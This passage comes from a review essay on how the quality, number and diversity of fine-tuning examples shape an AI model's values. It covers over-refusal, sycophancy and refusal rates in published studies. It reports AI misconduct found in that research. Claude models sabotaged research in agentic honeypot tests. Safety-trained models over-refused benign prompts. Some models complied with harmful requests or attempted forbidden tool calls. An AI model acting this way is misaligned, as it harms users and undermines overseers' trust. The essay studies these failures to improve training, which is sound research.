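because the probabilities of all responses always sum to one. Such samples are as familiar as text can be, and on average they teach nothing. Filtering them does create a lesson, but only about whatever the filter removes. If Sonnet 4 already resisted most of the synthetic honeypots, then most of the 10,000 plain transcripts showed it doing what it would have done anyway. That may be why they had so little effect.

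"Quality" therefore has two meanings here. For Kutasov and colleagues, a good response shows the right conduct and explains it well, which a reader could judge without knowing anything about the student model. Perplexity measures how well a response suits a particular student, so the same text can score well for one model and badly for another. It does not measure conduct. For a base model trained on a lot of flattery, "Yes, well done" may be a less surprising reply than "No: 56". Harada and colleagues tested mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction-following, along with one benchmark of truthfulness, but not harmlessness or sycophancy, so their result gives no reason to expect that low-perplexity data would make a model more honest with its users.

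The two ideas can work together if the developer applies them in the right order. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) describes GRAPE, which chooses among several teachers' responses to the same prompt by how probable each is under the student. In the paper's experiments, every candidate had already reached the correct answer, so familiarity to the student only decided between acceptable responses. A developer could do the same for values by first discarding responses with bad conduct or bad reasons, then picking the most familiar of the rest. The difficult-advice pipeline may have come close to this by accident. Sonnet 4 rewrote the responses it then learned from, so they expressed the constitution's principles in the student's own phrasing.

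## How many prompts does it take?

Rewriting responses against a constitution costs money for every prompt, so a developer needs to know how many prompts the dataset needs. Since 2021, several groups have changed how a model behaves with surprisingly few examples, between 80 and 2,000. Most of them measured helpfulness or refusals, though, and it is less clear how many examples a broader value needs.

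### Early results with small sets

The first well-known result came from OpenAI, in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021). Solaiman and Dennison changed how GPT-3 discussed sensitive subjects by fine-tuning it on 80 questions and answers. They first wrote down positions on eight topics, including violence, health and relationships. On human appearance, for instance, they wanted the model to treat beauty as subjective and oppose unhealthy standards. Seventy of the questions were about broad subjects, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. The other ten covered topics where the model had initially done badly, such as what makes a person beautiful. A professional writer wrote the answers, which were 40 to 340 words long.

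Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, making two passes over the data. The largest model processed four examples at a time, so it was updated only 40 times. They asked each model 40 new questions. Three raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the written positions, without knowing which model had produced it. The fine-tuned models scored consistently higher than the originals, and the largest models improved most. The average score rose from 2.38 to 3.58 on political subjects and from 3.04 to 4.23 on relationships, but only from 3.26 to 3.47 on terrorism. On most tests of general ability, the largest fine-tuned model stayed within 1% of the original.

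As a control, they trained other copies on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. These copies produced less toxic text than the original models but more than the values-trained ones. However, the test consisted entirely of questions, and the control passages didn't answer any. Some of the advantage of the 80 examples may therefore come from teaching the model to answer questions in a measured tone, whatever positions the answers took.

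Solaiman and Dennison also chose the number 80 using mostly measures of format, which don't show how many examples it takes to teach a value. They fine-tuned the largest model on growing numbers of examples and found that punctuation, answer length and success at answering the question levelled off at around 60. Response quality mattered even with so few examples. In a first attempt, one of the researchers wrote the answers herself, and the resulting model wrote worse and tended to give more biased answers.

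Two years later, in *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case for small datasets. They fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, an early base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompt-response pairs, or about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 pairs from Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and drew 50 from an academic collection. They varied the prompts as much as they could but kept the style of the responses uniform.

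Human judges rated LIMA's responses to 300 test prompts at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. The figure was 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than the same base model fine-tuned on the 52,000 examples in Alpaca.

Zhou and colleagues then varied quantity, diversity and quality separately. They used a smaller model with 7 billion parameters and had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of its responses from 1 to 6:

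| Property | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Up to 16 times as many filtered Stack Exchange examples | No improvement |
| Diversity | 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange or from wikiHow | Stack Exchange significantly better |
| Quality | 2,000 Stack Exchange examples with or without filtering | Filtered examples better by 0.5 points |

The quantity comparison is the cleanest, because all the data came from the same filtered source. In the diversity comparison, the wikiHow prompts were all "how to" questions, but the two sites also differ in subject matter and in how people write answers, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. The quality filter selected for popular questions as well as good answers, and it removed answers that were short or written in the first person, so it also changed the prompts and the length and style of the answers. Harada and colleagues later found that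 LIMA's data had no substantial advantage over larger model-written collections, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on these results.

All three comparisons measured helpfulness. Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 training prompts were toxic or malicious, and each was paired with a response that declined at least part of the request and explained why. The trained model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten malicious ones. In one failure, a user planned to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to make it sleep, and the model recommended a drug and explained how to give it. Training on 1,000 examples made LIMA a fairly good assistant, but including 13 about harm did not make it reliably harmless.

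### Why might a small set be enough?

Zhou and colleagues explain their result with the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities during pre-training, and fine-tuning teaches it which of the formats it already knows to use with users. If the same is true of values, fine-tuning would only have to select a character that the base model can already imitate, which should take far less data than building one.

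A simple model gives a sense of how much less. Suppose a base model's output is a mixture of two characters, a candid adviser and a flatterer, and the adviser starts at odds of one to a million. If training worked like a statistician weighing evidence, a dataset $D$ of $n$ pairs would change the odds as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{candid} \mid D)}{P(\text{flatterer} \mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{candid})}{P(\text{flatterer})} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(y_i \mid x_i, \text{candid})}{p(y_i \mid x_i, \text{flatterer})}$$

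Suppose the odds start at a million to one against the candid adviser. If the candid adviser is twice as likely as the flatterer to write each training response, 20 examples bring the odds to about even, since $2^{20}$ is about a million. Ten more make the candid adviser about a thousand times likelier than the flatterer. If the responses are vaguer, and the candid adviser is only 1.1 times as likely to write each one, it takes about 145 examples to reach even odds. Both characters are about equally likely to praise a good poem, so even thousands of such examples would teach the model very little.

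SFT doesn't literally perform this calculation, but the calculation shows why the number of prompts needed isn't fixed. The number depends on how many alternatives each example rules out. More data of the same kind doesn't help if it leaves the same alternatives open. For example, a dataset of poems leaves them open no matter how large it is.

Some of the early results fit the hypothesis well. LIMA's 1,000 training examples were all single-turn, and the model often failed to follow longer conversations. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 multi-turn conversations, the share of excellent turns in test chats rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty conversations seem too few to build that ability from nothing. Similarly, 34 of Solaiman and Dennison's 40 test questions had no close counterpart in the training data. They suspect that the model drew on pre-training text that already showed the behaviour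 they wanted, and warn that the method may work less well for cultures that are rare in that text.

LIMA's failures also fit the hypothesis. Its reply about the dog began "I have used Benadryl", as a forum post might, and most of its training responses came from online communities. If fine-tuning selects a character, it may select a helpful forum user, who will not necessarily refuse a harmful request.

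### What happens as safety examples are added?

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of varying the number of safety examples. They added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general ones from Alpaca. The safety prompts were questions that people had used to provoke an Anthropic model into harmful output, reworded as instructions. GPT-3.5 wrote the responses, most of which were refusals. Bianchi and colleagues fine-tuned three base models with 7 or 13 billion parameters and found similar patterns in all of them.

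Without safety examples, LLaMA 7B responded unsafely to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness scores began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced them substantially. The added examples didn't noticeably damage the model's general ability. Its win rate on a standard helpfulness comparison stayed between 30% and about 34% regardless of how many were added, with no clear trend.

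However, over-refusal rose with the number of safety examples. Bianchi and colleagues tested for it with 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest. The model trained on 2,000 safety examples gave an exaggerated safety response to more than half of them. Adding examples beyond the first 1,000 or so therefore improved safety only a little and made the model much less useful.

This doesn't mean that 2,000 safety examples are too many in general. Adding more of them also raised their share of the training data, to about 9%. The dataset also had too few safe prompts that resembled dangerous ones, which Bianchi and colleagues suspect was one cause of the over-refusal. In terms of the odds calculation, nearly every safety example was consistent with both refusing harmful requests and refusing anything that mentions killing.

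Another of their experiments shows the limits of the superficial alignment hypothesis. They trained some models on the original questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", instead of the instructions, such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." These models complied with unsafe instructions more often than the models trained on instructions. Even a model with no safety training tended to reject a hateful claim when asked whether it agreed, but would argue for it when told to.

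The model had evidently picked up an acceptable opinion before any safety training, as the hypothesis predicts. But it didn't act on that opinion when given an instruction, and training it to refuse harmful questions only partly fixed this. So even if fine-tuning mostly selects behaviour that already exists, it also has to teach the model when to use that behaviour, and a small dataset can do the first without the second.

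### Does more data help if it is good enough?

By 2025, researchers were applying the same idea to reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. For *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected about 41,000 distinct harmful requests. They gave each request and the relevant safety policy to DeepSeek-R1, a large open reasoning model, which wrote the reasoning and answer. GPT-4o then scored every example for safety, correct use of the policy and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three, and Wang and colleagues cut these to 1,000, balanced across categories and sources.

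Fine-tuning five smaller reasoning models on the 1,000 examples raised the average share of safe responses on four benchmarks from 35.8% to 90.3% for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 68.4% to 96.1% for the largest, with 32 billion. Scores on mathematics, coding and knowledge fell by an average of 1.1 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues also compared their data with SafeChain, an earlier set of 40,000 safety examples with reasoning. The table gives the average share of safe responses for two of the models:

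| Training data | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| No added safety data | 35.8% | 45.4% |
| SafeChain, 1,000 random examples | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 examples | 71.3% | 70.6% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 medium-scoring examples | 76.0% | 83.9% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 high-scoring examples | 90.3% | 93.3% |

Using 40 times as much SafeChain data improved safety by 5.2 and 3.5 points. Replacing 1,000 medium-scoring STAR-1 examples with 1,000 high-scoring ones improved it by 14.3 and 9.4 points. The two STAR-1 sets contain different prompts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the responses. The table also doesn't show whether 10,000 equally good examples would improve safety further.

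In a further test, Wang and colleagues kept the same 1,000 prompts but removed the reasoning from the responses, leaving only the final answers. The 1.5B reasoning model trained on this version reached just 54.1%. The results were different for conventional chat models. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, reached 97.7% without the reasoning and 91.4% with it. Whether 1,000 prompts are enough therefore depends on the responses and on the model being trained.

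STAR-1 also led to over-refusal. Across two models, an average of 68.9% of XSTest responses were not over-refusals. Adding up to 915 harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones raised this share to 78.1% but lowered the average safety rate from 94.0% to 90.3%.

More safety data can even make a model less safe. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three chat models that already had safety training on seven ordinary tasks, including mathematics and translation. Such fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so they mixed in one safety example for every 100 task examples, or roughly 70 to 100 in total. They measured the unsafe-response rate, which they call the attack success rate. These are the averages for Llama 3 8B:

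| Safety examples mixed in | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 20.24% |
| Random examples from BeaverTails | 59.23% |
| Random examples from Aegis | 7.50% |
| BeaverTails examples chosen by DataRx | 13.70% |
| Aegis examples chosen by DataRx | 4.31% |

Training on about 100 random examples from BeaverTails, an open safety dataset, nearly tripled the rate of unsafe responses, while the same number from Aegis, another open safety dataset, cut it by almost two thirds. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to noisy examples in BeaverTails. In a separate test, they varied the proportion of safety data in mathematics training. More BeaverTails data made the models less safe. A little Aegis data made them much safer, but adding more sometimes raised the attack success rate again. They suggest that the models overfitted to the limited range of risks in those examples, which would make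 them worse at refusing unfamiliar requests.

The DataRx method aims to select the examples that would change the model most. The model first answers each harmful prompt. DataRx then uses the model's internal activations to compare how strongly that answer and the dataset's answer resemble a refusal, and keeps the examples with the largest gap. It also selects only from refusals of harmful requests, which probably explains much of its advantage on a noisy dataset. Another method that kept only such refusals and balanced them by category lowered the BeaverTails figure from 59.23% to 27.89%.

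They also ran a simpler experiment, which is more informative because it paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal. In all three models, training on prompts the model had previously answered unsafely made it safer than training on prompts it had already refused. The odds calculation also predicts this, because an example of what the model already does rules out almost nothing.

The early plateau may be specific to training by imitation, as in SFT. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, found that DPO kept making a small model safer as they added comparisons between responses. For SFT, the evidence suggests that a few hundred to a thousand well-chosen examples can produce most of the available gain in refusing direct harmful requests. The evidence here includes no comparable curve for sycophancy or for conduct in unfamiliar situations, and the number of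 examples needed for those might be quite different.

### More prompts or more responses to each?

Suppose the team that wants to train flattery out of its model can write at most 1,000 responses. It could write one for each of 1,000 prompts or four for each of 250. Both plans produce 1,000 training pairs and, if the responses are equally long, the same number of response tokens.

The two datasets would teach different things. With one response per prompt, a model can push its loss towards zero by memorising the wording. With four different responses to a prompt $x$, it can't, because their probabilities can sum to at most one:

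$$-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} \log p_\theta(y_j \mid x) \;\geq\; \log 4 \approx 1.39$$

The loss is lowest when the model gives each of the four responses a probability of a quarter, so the model has to learn that several wordings are acceptable. If the replies to a user who thinks 7 × 8 is 54 are "No: 56", "It's 56", "Not quite, 56" and "56, actually", all four contain the correction but only one uses a colon. However, the training data then shows candour in 250 situations instead of 1,000, which makes it harder to rule out that the model learns a narrow lesson, such as correcting arithmetic.

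Song, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran the closest experiment to this choice in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*. They concluded that, for a fixed amount of annotation, more responses to fewer prompts work better. Their prompts came from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, which has two responses per prompt. They used two other models to add a third and a fourth response, and ranked all four with a reward model. They then compared datasets with the same total number of ranked responses.

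In the SFT part of the study, however, the model trained only on the top-ranked response to each prompt. "Four responses" therefore means the best of four, and the other three never entered the training data. These are the SFT results, as average scores from a second reward model:

| Prompts | Response used for training | OPT 1.3B | LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | Best of 2 | 52.63 | 54.63 |
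| 16,000 | Best of 3 | 54.18 | 55.53 |
| 12,000 | Best of 4 | 55.06 | 56.13 |
| 3,000 | Best of 2 | 50.47 | 53.80 |
| 2,000 | Best of 3 | 51.26 | 53.74 |
| 1,500 | Best of 4 | 51.93 | 55.05 |

Every model trained for 4,000 steps, regardless of how many prompts it had. The best-of-four datasets had half as many prompts as the best-of-two datasets but better responses, and models trained on them did better in all four comparisons. LLaMA was trained only once on each dataset, which may explain the one small dip in its column.

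Song and colleagues also tested other combinations, which showed that adding prompts helped, but adding candidates helped more. When they kept the best of four candidates and doubled the number of prompts, the SFT scores rose by 1.1 to 1.2 points. When they kept the larger number of prompts and doubled the candidates from two to four, scores rose by 2.3 to 3.6 points.

This is what one would expect from picking the best of several drafts. If draft quality follows a normal distribution, the best of two drafts averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four averages 1.03 above it. The study therefore compares prompt count with response quality, and its result agrees with those from LIMA and STAR-1. Part of the gain might also come from the two added models, if one of them wrote responses that the reward models scored highly.

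The study doesn't settle the team's original choice, because none of its SFT models trained on several responses to the same prompt or on prompts with only one candidate response. Its smallest dataset also had 1,500 prompts, six times the team's 250. The study does support a plan the team hadn't considered, which is to write four drafts for each of 250 prompts, keep the best draft for each, and train on only those 250 pairs.

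Its relevance to values is also limited. The scores come from a reward model, which may give flattery high scores if people prefer it. Song and colleagues report separate harmlessness scores only for a different training method, which learns from the whole ranking of responses. With that method, 12,000 prompts with four responses each scored 59.24 and 24,000 prompts with two each scored 57.01, so fewer prompts with more responses again scored higher. But the test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts. If training on fewer prompts had taught a model to behave well only on similar prompts, its score on this test would have dropped little.

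The team's best plan therefore depends on what its users will ask. If they will mostly share poems, as in the training data, 250 prompts with carefully chosen replies are probably the better choice. If they will also ask about business plans and health, the team has more reason to pay for new prompts, if it can still afford a good response to each.

The number of prompts is a crude measure of what they cover, because a thousand prompts can be near-copies of each other. Song and colleagues proposed a measure that multiplies the share of distinct word pairs in the prompts by the square root of the number of prompts. Reward scores followed this measure more closely than a straight-line function of the count. But this is weak evidence that variety in the prompts affected the scores, because the square root alone would produce a curve that flattens as the dataset grows, much as the scores did.

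## What does prompt diversity add?

A dataset's prompts can vary a lot in topic while their wording or situation stays the same. Most research has varied the topics and measured general helpfulness, with modest gains. A smaller number of experiments on values suggest that covering more kinds of harm helps a little, and that varying the context of a request, such as the system prompt and the available tools, also helps.

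### How to measure diversity

Song and colleagues' measure counted distinct pairs of words, but people can make the same request in many different words. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Macro to Micro*, describe three levels at which to look for variety:

- Topics: a program turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar embeddings into clusters. A dataset that draws on more clusters is more diverse.
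- Tags: a language model labels each prompt with several tags for things like its subject, intent and sentiment, and a program merges tags that mean the same thing. A prompt belongs to one topic cluster but has about four tags.
- Tokens: a program counts the different tokens in the dataset. Li and colleagues leave out tokens that occur more than 500 times, which are mostly articles, prepositions and word endings, and those that occur fewer than 10 times, which tend to be names and typos.

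Counting clusters ignores how similar the clusters are to each other. The Vendi score, which *Spokes* (2026) explains, takes this into account. For $n$ prompts, let $K$ be a table of similarities in which entry $K_{ij}$ compares prompts $i$ and $j$, and each prompt has a similarity of 1 with itself. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$ add up to one, and the score is

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

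The score is roughly the number of truly different prompts in the dataset. Suppose the team training flattery out of its model has 100 poem prompts, and the embedding treats them all as identical. Then $K/n$ has a single non-zero eigenvalue, 1, and the score is 1. With 400 poem prompts, the score is still 1. With 25 prompts on each of four unrelated topics, there are four eigenvalues of 0.25 and the score is 4. Real prompts are never quite identical or quite unrelated, so real scores fall between these extremes.

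The score depends on what counts as similar. A variant called G-Vendi compares gradients, the directions in which each example would push a model's parameters during training, so two examples are similar if they would teach the model much the same thing. In *Prismatic Synthesis* (2025), G-Vendi predicted models' performance on unfamiliar reasoning problems better than a Vendi score based on embeddings from a model 14 times larger. Diversity often mattered more than dataset size for these problems, but size mattered more for problems like those in the training data, where extra diversity didn't reliably help beyond a minimum amount. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (2025) proposes another measure, NovelSum, which combines the distances between examples with the density of the data around them. NovelSum correlated well with scores on two benchmarks of general helpfulness.

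These results all measure general ability, and the same diversity measures could mislead a developer who is teaching values. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a person?" share most of their words, so adding one to a dataset that contains the other may barely change its measured diversity. But the two prompts need opposite responses, and training on both teaches a model something that neither could teach alone. G-Vendi would probably distinguish them, because it uses gradients, which depend on the response as well as the prompt.

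### What does diversity do for general ability?

Li and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison of the three levels. They collected 117,000 prompts from open datasets and, to keep quality even, replaced the original responses with new ones written by Nemotron, an open model with 70 billion parameters. For each measure and each dataset size (10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 examples), they usually built seven datasets from this pool, ranging from the least to the most diverse they could manage, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each. They also used every measure to vary the diversity of the responses instead of the prompts.

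Nemotron then compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on 10,000 random examples. A score of 50 means that the two models did equally well. The table shows how many points the score changed from the least to the most diverse dataset, according to the straight lines that Li and colleagues fitted to their results:

| What varied | 10,000 examples | 20,000 examples | 30,000 examples |
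|---|---|---|---|
| Topics of prompts | +2.4 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
| Tags of prompts | +4.9 | +3.8 | +2.1 |
| Tokens in prompts | −5.5 | −2.8 | −1.8 |
| Topics of responses | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Tags of responses | +3.6 | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| Tokens in responses | +5.4 | +6.7 | +10.1 |

More varied topics and tags in the prompts improved the models slightly, and by less as the datasets grew. One possible reason is that even the least diverse 30,000 examples from a pool of 117,000 have to include a fair amount of variety. (Zhou and colleagues' comparison of Stack Exchange with wikiHow also favoured varied prompts, though the two sites differed in other ways.) More varied tokens in the prompts, meaning a wider vocabulary, made the models worse.

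The largest gains came from more varied tokens in the responses. Li and colleagues point out that SFT computes its loss on response tokens, so variety there affects training directly. Longer responses also went with higher scores (a correlation of 0.73), so length could have explained the result, but the effect of token variety remained when they held responses to about 500 tokens. It is still unclear what this measure captures. When they counted words instead of the model's own tokens, they found no clear relationship with performance, which is odd if the benefit comes from richer language. Li and colleagues kept the same interpretation in the version published at AAAI 2026, and suggest that counting words doesn't match how the model receives text.

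The table has other limitations. The least and most diverse datasets are further apart on some measures than on others, so a larger change doesn't necessarily mean that a given amount of variety matters more. Nemotron wrote the training responses and also judged the results, which could reward models for sounding like Nemotron, although its verdicts differed from GPT-4 Turbo's only 8% of the time. More importantly for a developer who wants to teach values, the judge assessed general response quality, so a model could gain several points without becoming safer or more candid.

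### Choosing safety examples by category and behaviour

In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) tested how diversity affects harmlessness. They wanted to know which safety examples to choose when a developer can use only a few. They fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on 20,000 general examples from Alpaca plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples from the pool that Bianchi and colleagues created.

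Pham and colleagues used a language model to label each of the 2,483 examples in the pool with the kinds of harm it involved. A classifier then sorted the examples by whether the request was harmful and whether the response refused it. The pool included refusals of harmful requests, such as a request for steps to steal from Starbucks, as well as safe answers to harmful requests, ordinary answers to safe requests, and refusals of safe requests. In a preliminary test, they added 50 examples of one type at a time. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harmful output the most, and helpfulness stayed about the same.

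They then compared six selection methods with random choice, within a framework that they call behaviour-aware sampling. One of the six, stratified safety sampling, takes equal numbers of examples from each harm category. Its behavioural variant combines both criteria, taking equal numbers from each category but using only refusals of harmful requests. In the table, each cell gives the average harmfulness score on 700 harmful prompts, from 0 for no harm to 4 for severe harm, followed by the attack success rate on a separate benchmark of jailbreaks:

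| Safety examples | Random choice | Spread across categories | Spread across categories, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 (50.7%) | 2.13 (49.5%) | 2.07 (46.9%) |
| 100 | 1.84 (38.7%) | 1.82 (37.1%) | 1.59 (31.4%) |
| 150 | 1.48 (27.4%) | 1.32 (23.4%) | 1.19 (20.4%) |
| 250 | 0.95 (14.4%) | 0.88 (13.3%) | 0.80 (11.9%) |
| 1,000 | 0.57 (7.1%) | 0.53 (6.4%) | 0.53 (6.3%) |

The harmfulness score was 2.37 without any safety examples. The combined method's score was 4% lower than random selection's with 50 examples, 14% lower with 100 and 20% lower with 150, but most of this advantage was gone by 1,000. With 50 or 100 examples, spreading them across categories was barely better than choosing at random, so most of the early gain came from selecting refusals, which depends on the responses as much as the prompts.

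The abstract reports a larger effect, a reduction of up to 41% with 0.05% more data. The 41% matches the result of a different method, which picks refusals that closely resemble known examples of each category. With 100 examples, this method scored 1.39, 41% below the model with no safety data but only 24% below the model with 100 random examples. And 100 examples are 0.5% of 20,000, not 0.05%. The method did slightly worse with 150 examples than with 100, so its best result may be partly due to chance.

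Random selection already covers most categories, so it isn't surprising that deliberately spreading examples across them adds so little. With 14 equally common categories, a random sample of 50 would have only a 2.5% chance of missing any particular one. A category that made up only 2% of the pool would still appear in 87% of random samples of 100. Deliberate balancing should help more when the pool is lopsided or the sample is very small. Pham and colleagues' main test should also have favoured balancing, because its harm categories came from the same scheme they used to label the examples.

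Prompt count still mattered more than careful selection at these sizes. The model scored 0.95 with 250 random examples, well below its 1.19 with 150 examples chosen by the combined method. A developer with a large pool of decent safety examples may therefore do better by adding another hundred than by selecting carefully from the pool, at least until over-refusal becomes a problem. The combined method is more useful when each example is expensive. It also beat random choice at 50 and 100 examples on four other models, including Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, although the difference for Mistral at 100 was tiny.

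Drawing responses from more sources adds a different kind of diversity, and its effect on safety is less predictable. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) compared models fine-tuned on text from one other model with models fine-tuned on text from several. When the source models were small, mixing their text led to less harmful output than using a single source. With larger source models, mixing sometimes led to significantly more harmful output when the prompts included jailbreaks.

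### Does supervised fine-tuning just memorise its prompts?

In the well-known paper *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) suggested that SFT might be the wrong tool for anything that has to carry over to new situations. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks. The first was a card game in which the player combines four cards with arithmetic to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. The second was navigating a city, where the model learned to give directions such as "north" and "west", then had to use "left" and "right" instead.

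They gave the model some initial SFT in each case, then trained it further with either SFT or RL. These are its results under the rules it hadn't seen, as the share of games won or navigation steps chosen correctly:

| Task | Starting model | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
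| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

RL improved performance under the new rules, but only by about 3 points in the card game. Most of the gap between RL and SFT arose because SFT made performance worse. The model that had navigated well in text before SFT was almost always wrong afterwards.

The SFT loss covers only the prompts in the dataset, and every card prompt in training stated that face cards count as 10. A model that ignores this rule can therefore have the same loss as one that uses it, and ignoring a sentence that never changes may be easier to learn.

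Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained models to solve Sokoban with the words "up", "down", "left" and "right", then tested them on prompts that renamed these moves as numbers, letters or symbols. After ordinary SFT, Qwen 2.5 7B solved none of the renamed puzzles. When Lin and colleagues kept the new names in the prompt but changed the scoring to accept only the old words, the model succeeded 93% of the time. It could still solve the puzzles, but it kept answering with the old words despite the instructions.

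For the varied training data, they gave the four moves random names in every Sokoban example and explained the names in the prompt. In the card game, they varied the values of the face cards, again with an explanation. They also trained models on responses that included step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the success rates for Qwen:

| Test | Fixed prompts | Varied prompts | Fixed prompts, with reasoning | Varied prompts, with reasoning | RL |
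|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, moves named A to D | 0% | 92% | 73% | 97% | 76% |
| Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | 19% | 9% | 28% | 40% | 10% |
| Cards, face cards count as 5 | 23% | 71% | 90% | 93% | 80% |
| Cards, face cards count as 11, 12 and 13 | 6% | 7% | 86% | 89% | 80% |

Varied prompts alone raised the model's success on renamed moves from 0% to 92%, but they helped only with the kind of change that the training data had varied. They didn't help with harder puzzles, and they raised success on the original test by Chu and colleagues only from 6% to 7%. That test needs arithmetic with numbers above 10, which the training examples didn't contain, and solving it required reasoning in the responses. So the claim that varied prompts close the gap between SFT and RL holds for renamed moves and remapped cards, but not for the original test.

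In the reply, SFT also relied partly on RL. Lin and colleagues took their reasoning examples from a model they had first trained on each task with RL, and they kept only the correct ones. Their results therefore show that SFT can teach a model a general method that another model has already learned. They also reported the checkpoint with the best average across these tests, which probably inflates all the numbers somewhat.

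Later work tends to suggest that the data matter at least as much as the choice between SFT and RL. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) found that SFT can generalise as well as RL when it has enough data from a suitable source. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 20,000 examples of Countdown, a simple arithmetic game, with long written reasoning. It scored 41.7% on a hard mathematics competition, compared with 17.0% for the same base model trained on 20,000 varied mathematics problems with short solutions. A very narrow set of prompts can therefore produce broad gains if the responses demonstrate a method that works elsewhere, such as checking an answer or going back to try another approach.

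These findings may not fully apply to values, since none of Chu and colleagues' or Lin and colleagues' tests involved harm, honesty or flattery. Their tasks have rules that fit in a sentence and answers that a program can check, while it is often unclear what a value requires in a new situation. SFT also doesn't always fail so badly when the setting changes. For example, the difficult-advice dataset consisted only of conversations, but training on it improved Claude's conduct as an agent. The explanation for the failure still seems relevant, because it applies to any part of a prompt that stays the same throughout training.

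There is also some direct evidence that the results of safety training depend on the data. *Beyond SFT* (2025) compared several safety datasets for reasoning models under the same conditions. STAR-1 made the models safer, but others, including SafeChain, had little effect or made them worse. The paper argues for using RL as well as SFT. Generalisation can also harm values. Ren and colleagues found that training on mathematics with long reasoning made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. The effect was much smaller when they used the same questions and solutions without the long reasoning. They suspect that the models had learned to look for ways around obstacles, and treated refusal as one.

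### Topic and situation

Safety datasets often cover many topics while keeping the situation nearly constant. Nearly all the harmlessness data Anthropic used to train the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this is why the models behaved so badly in the honeypots. In their view, a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pre-training, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In the research-sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used randomly chosen names. The model's good conduct therefore depended partly on the AI's name, which has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong.

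Kutasov and colleagues then tested whether varying the situation would help. This experiment used RL rather than SFT, though it started from a model that had been through SFT. The original RL tasks covered many topics. In each, a user made a harmful request or attempted a jailbreak, usually with a short system prompt or none. The researchers kept every user message the same but added tool definitions and more varied and complex system prompts, some of which described circumstances in which it would supposedly be acceptable to help.

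The new tasks weren't much like the honeypots, because the model never needed the tools and was still talking to a human user. Even so, mixing them with the original tasks made the model's honeypot scores improve faster. Kutasov and colleagues call this improvement "small but significant" in their results, which fits the results better than the statement in their introduction that the new tasks reduced misalignment "substantially".

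The user messages were identical, so their topics and wording can't explain the gain. But the experiment changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the effect of each is unknown. A system prompt that gives reasons to help also makes a harmful request harder to refuse, and some of the benefit may have come from harder training examples rather than more varied ones. SFT might benefit in the same way, but this experiment didn't test that.

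Other results also suggest that the situation should be considered separately. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested whether six models would attempt forbidden tool calls. With a neutral system prompt, the models made no such attempt in 21% to 80% of interactions, but much of the safest models' lead came from not using tools at all. When they did use a tool, all six avoided forbidden attempts in only 11% to 24% of interactions. Adding a few sentences of safety instructions to the system prompt raised GPT-5.2's overall share of interactions without a forbidden attempt from 31% to 73%. This gain was larger than most of those from spreading training examples across topics.

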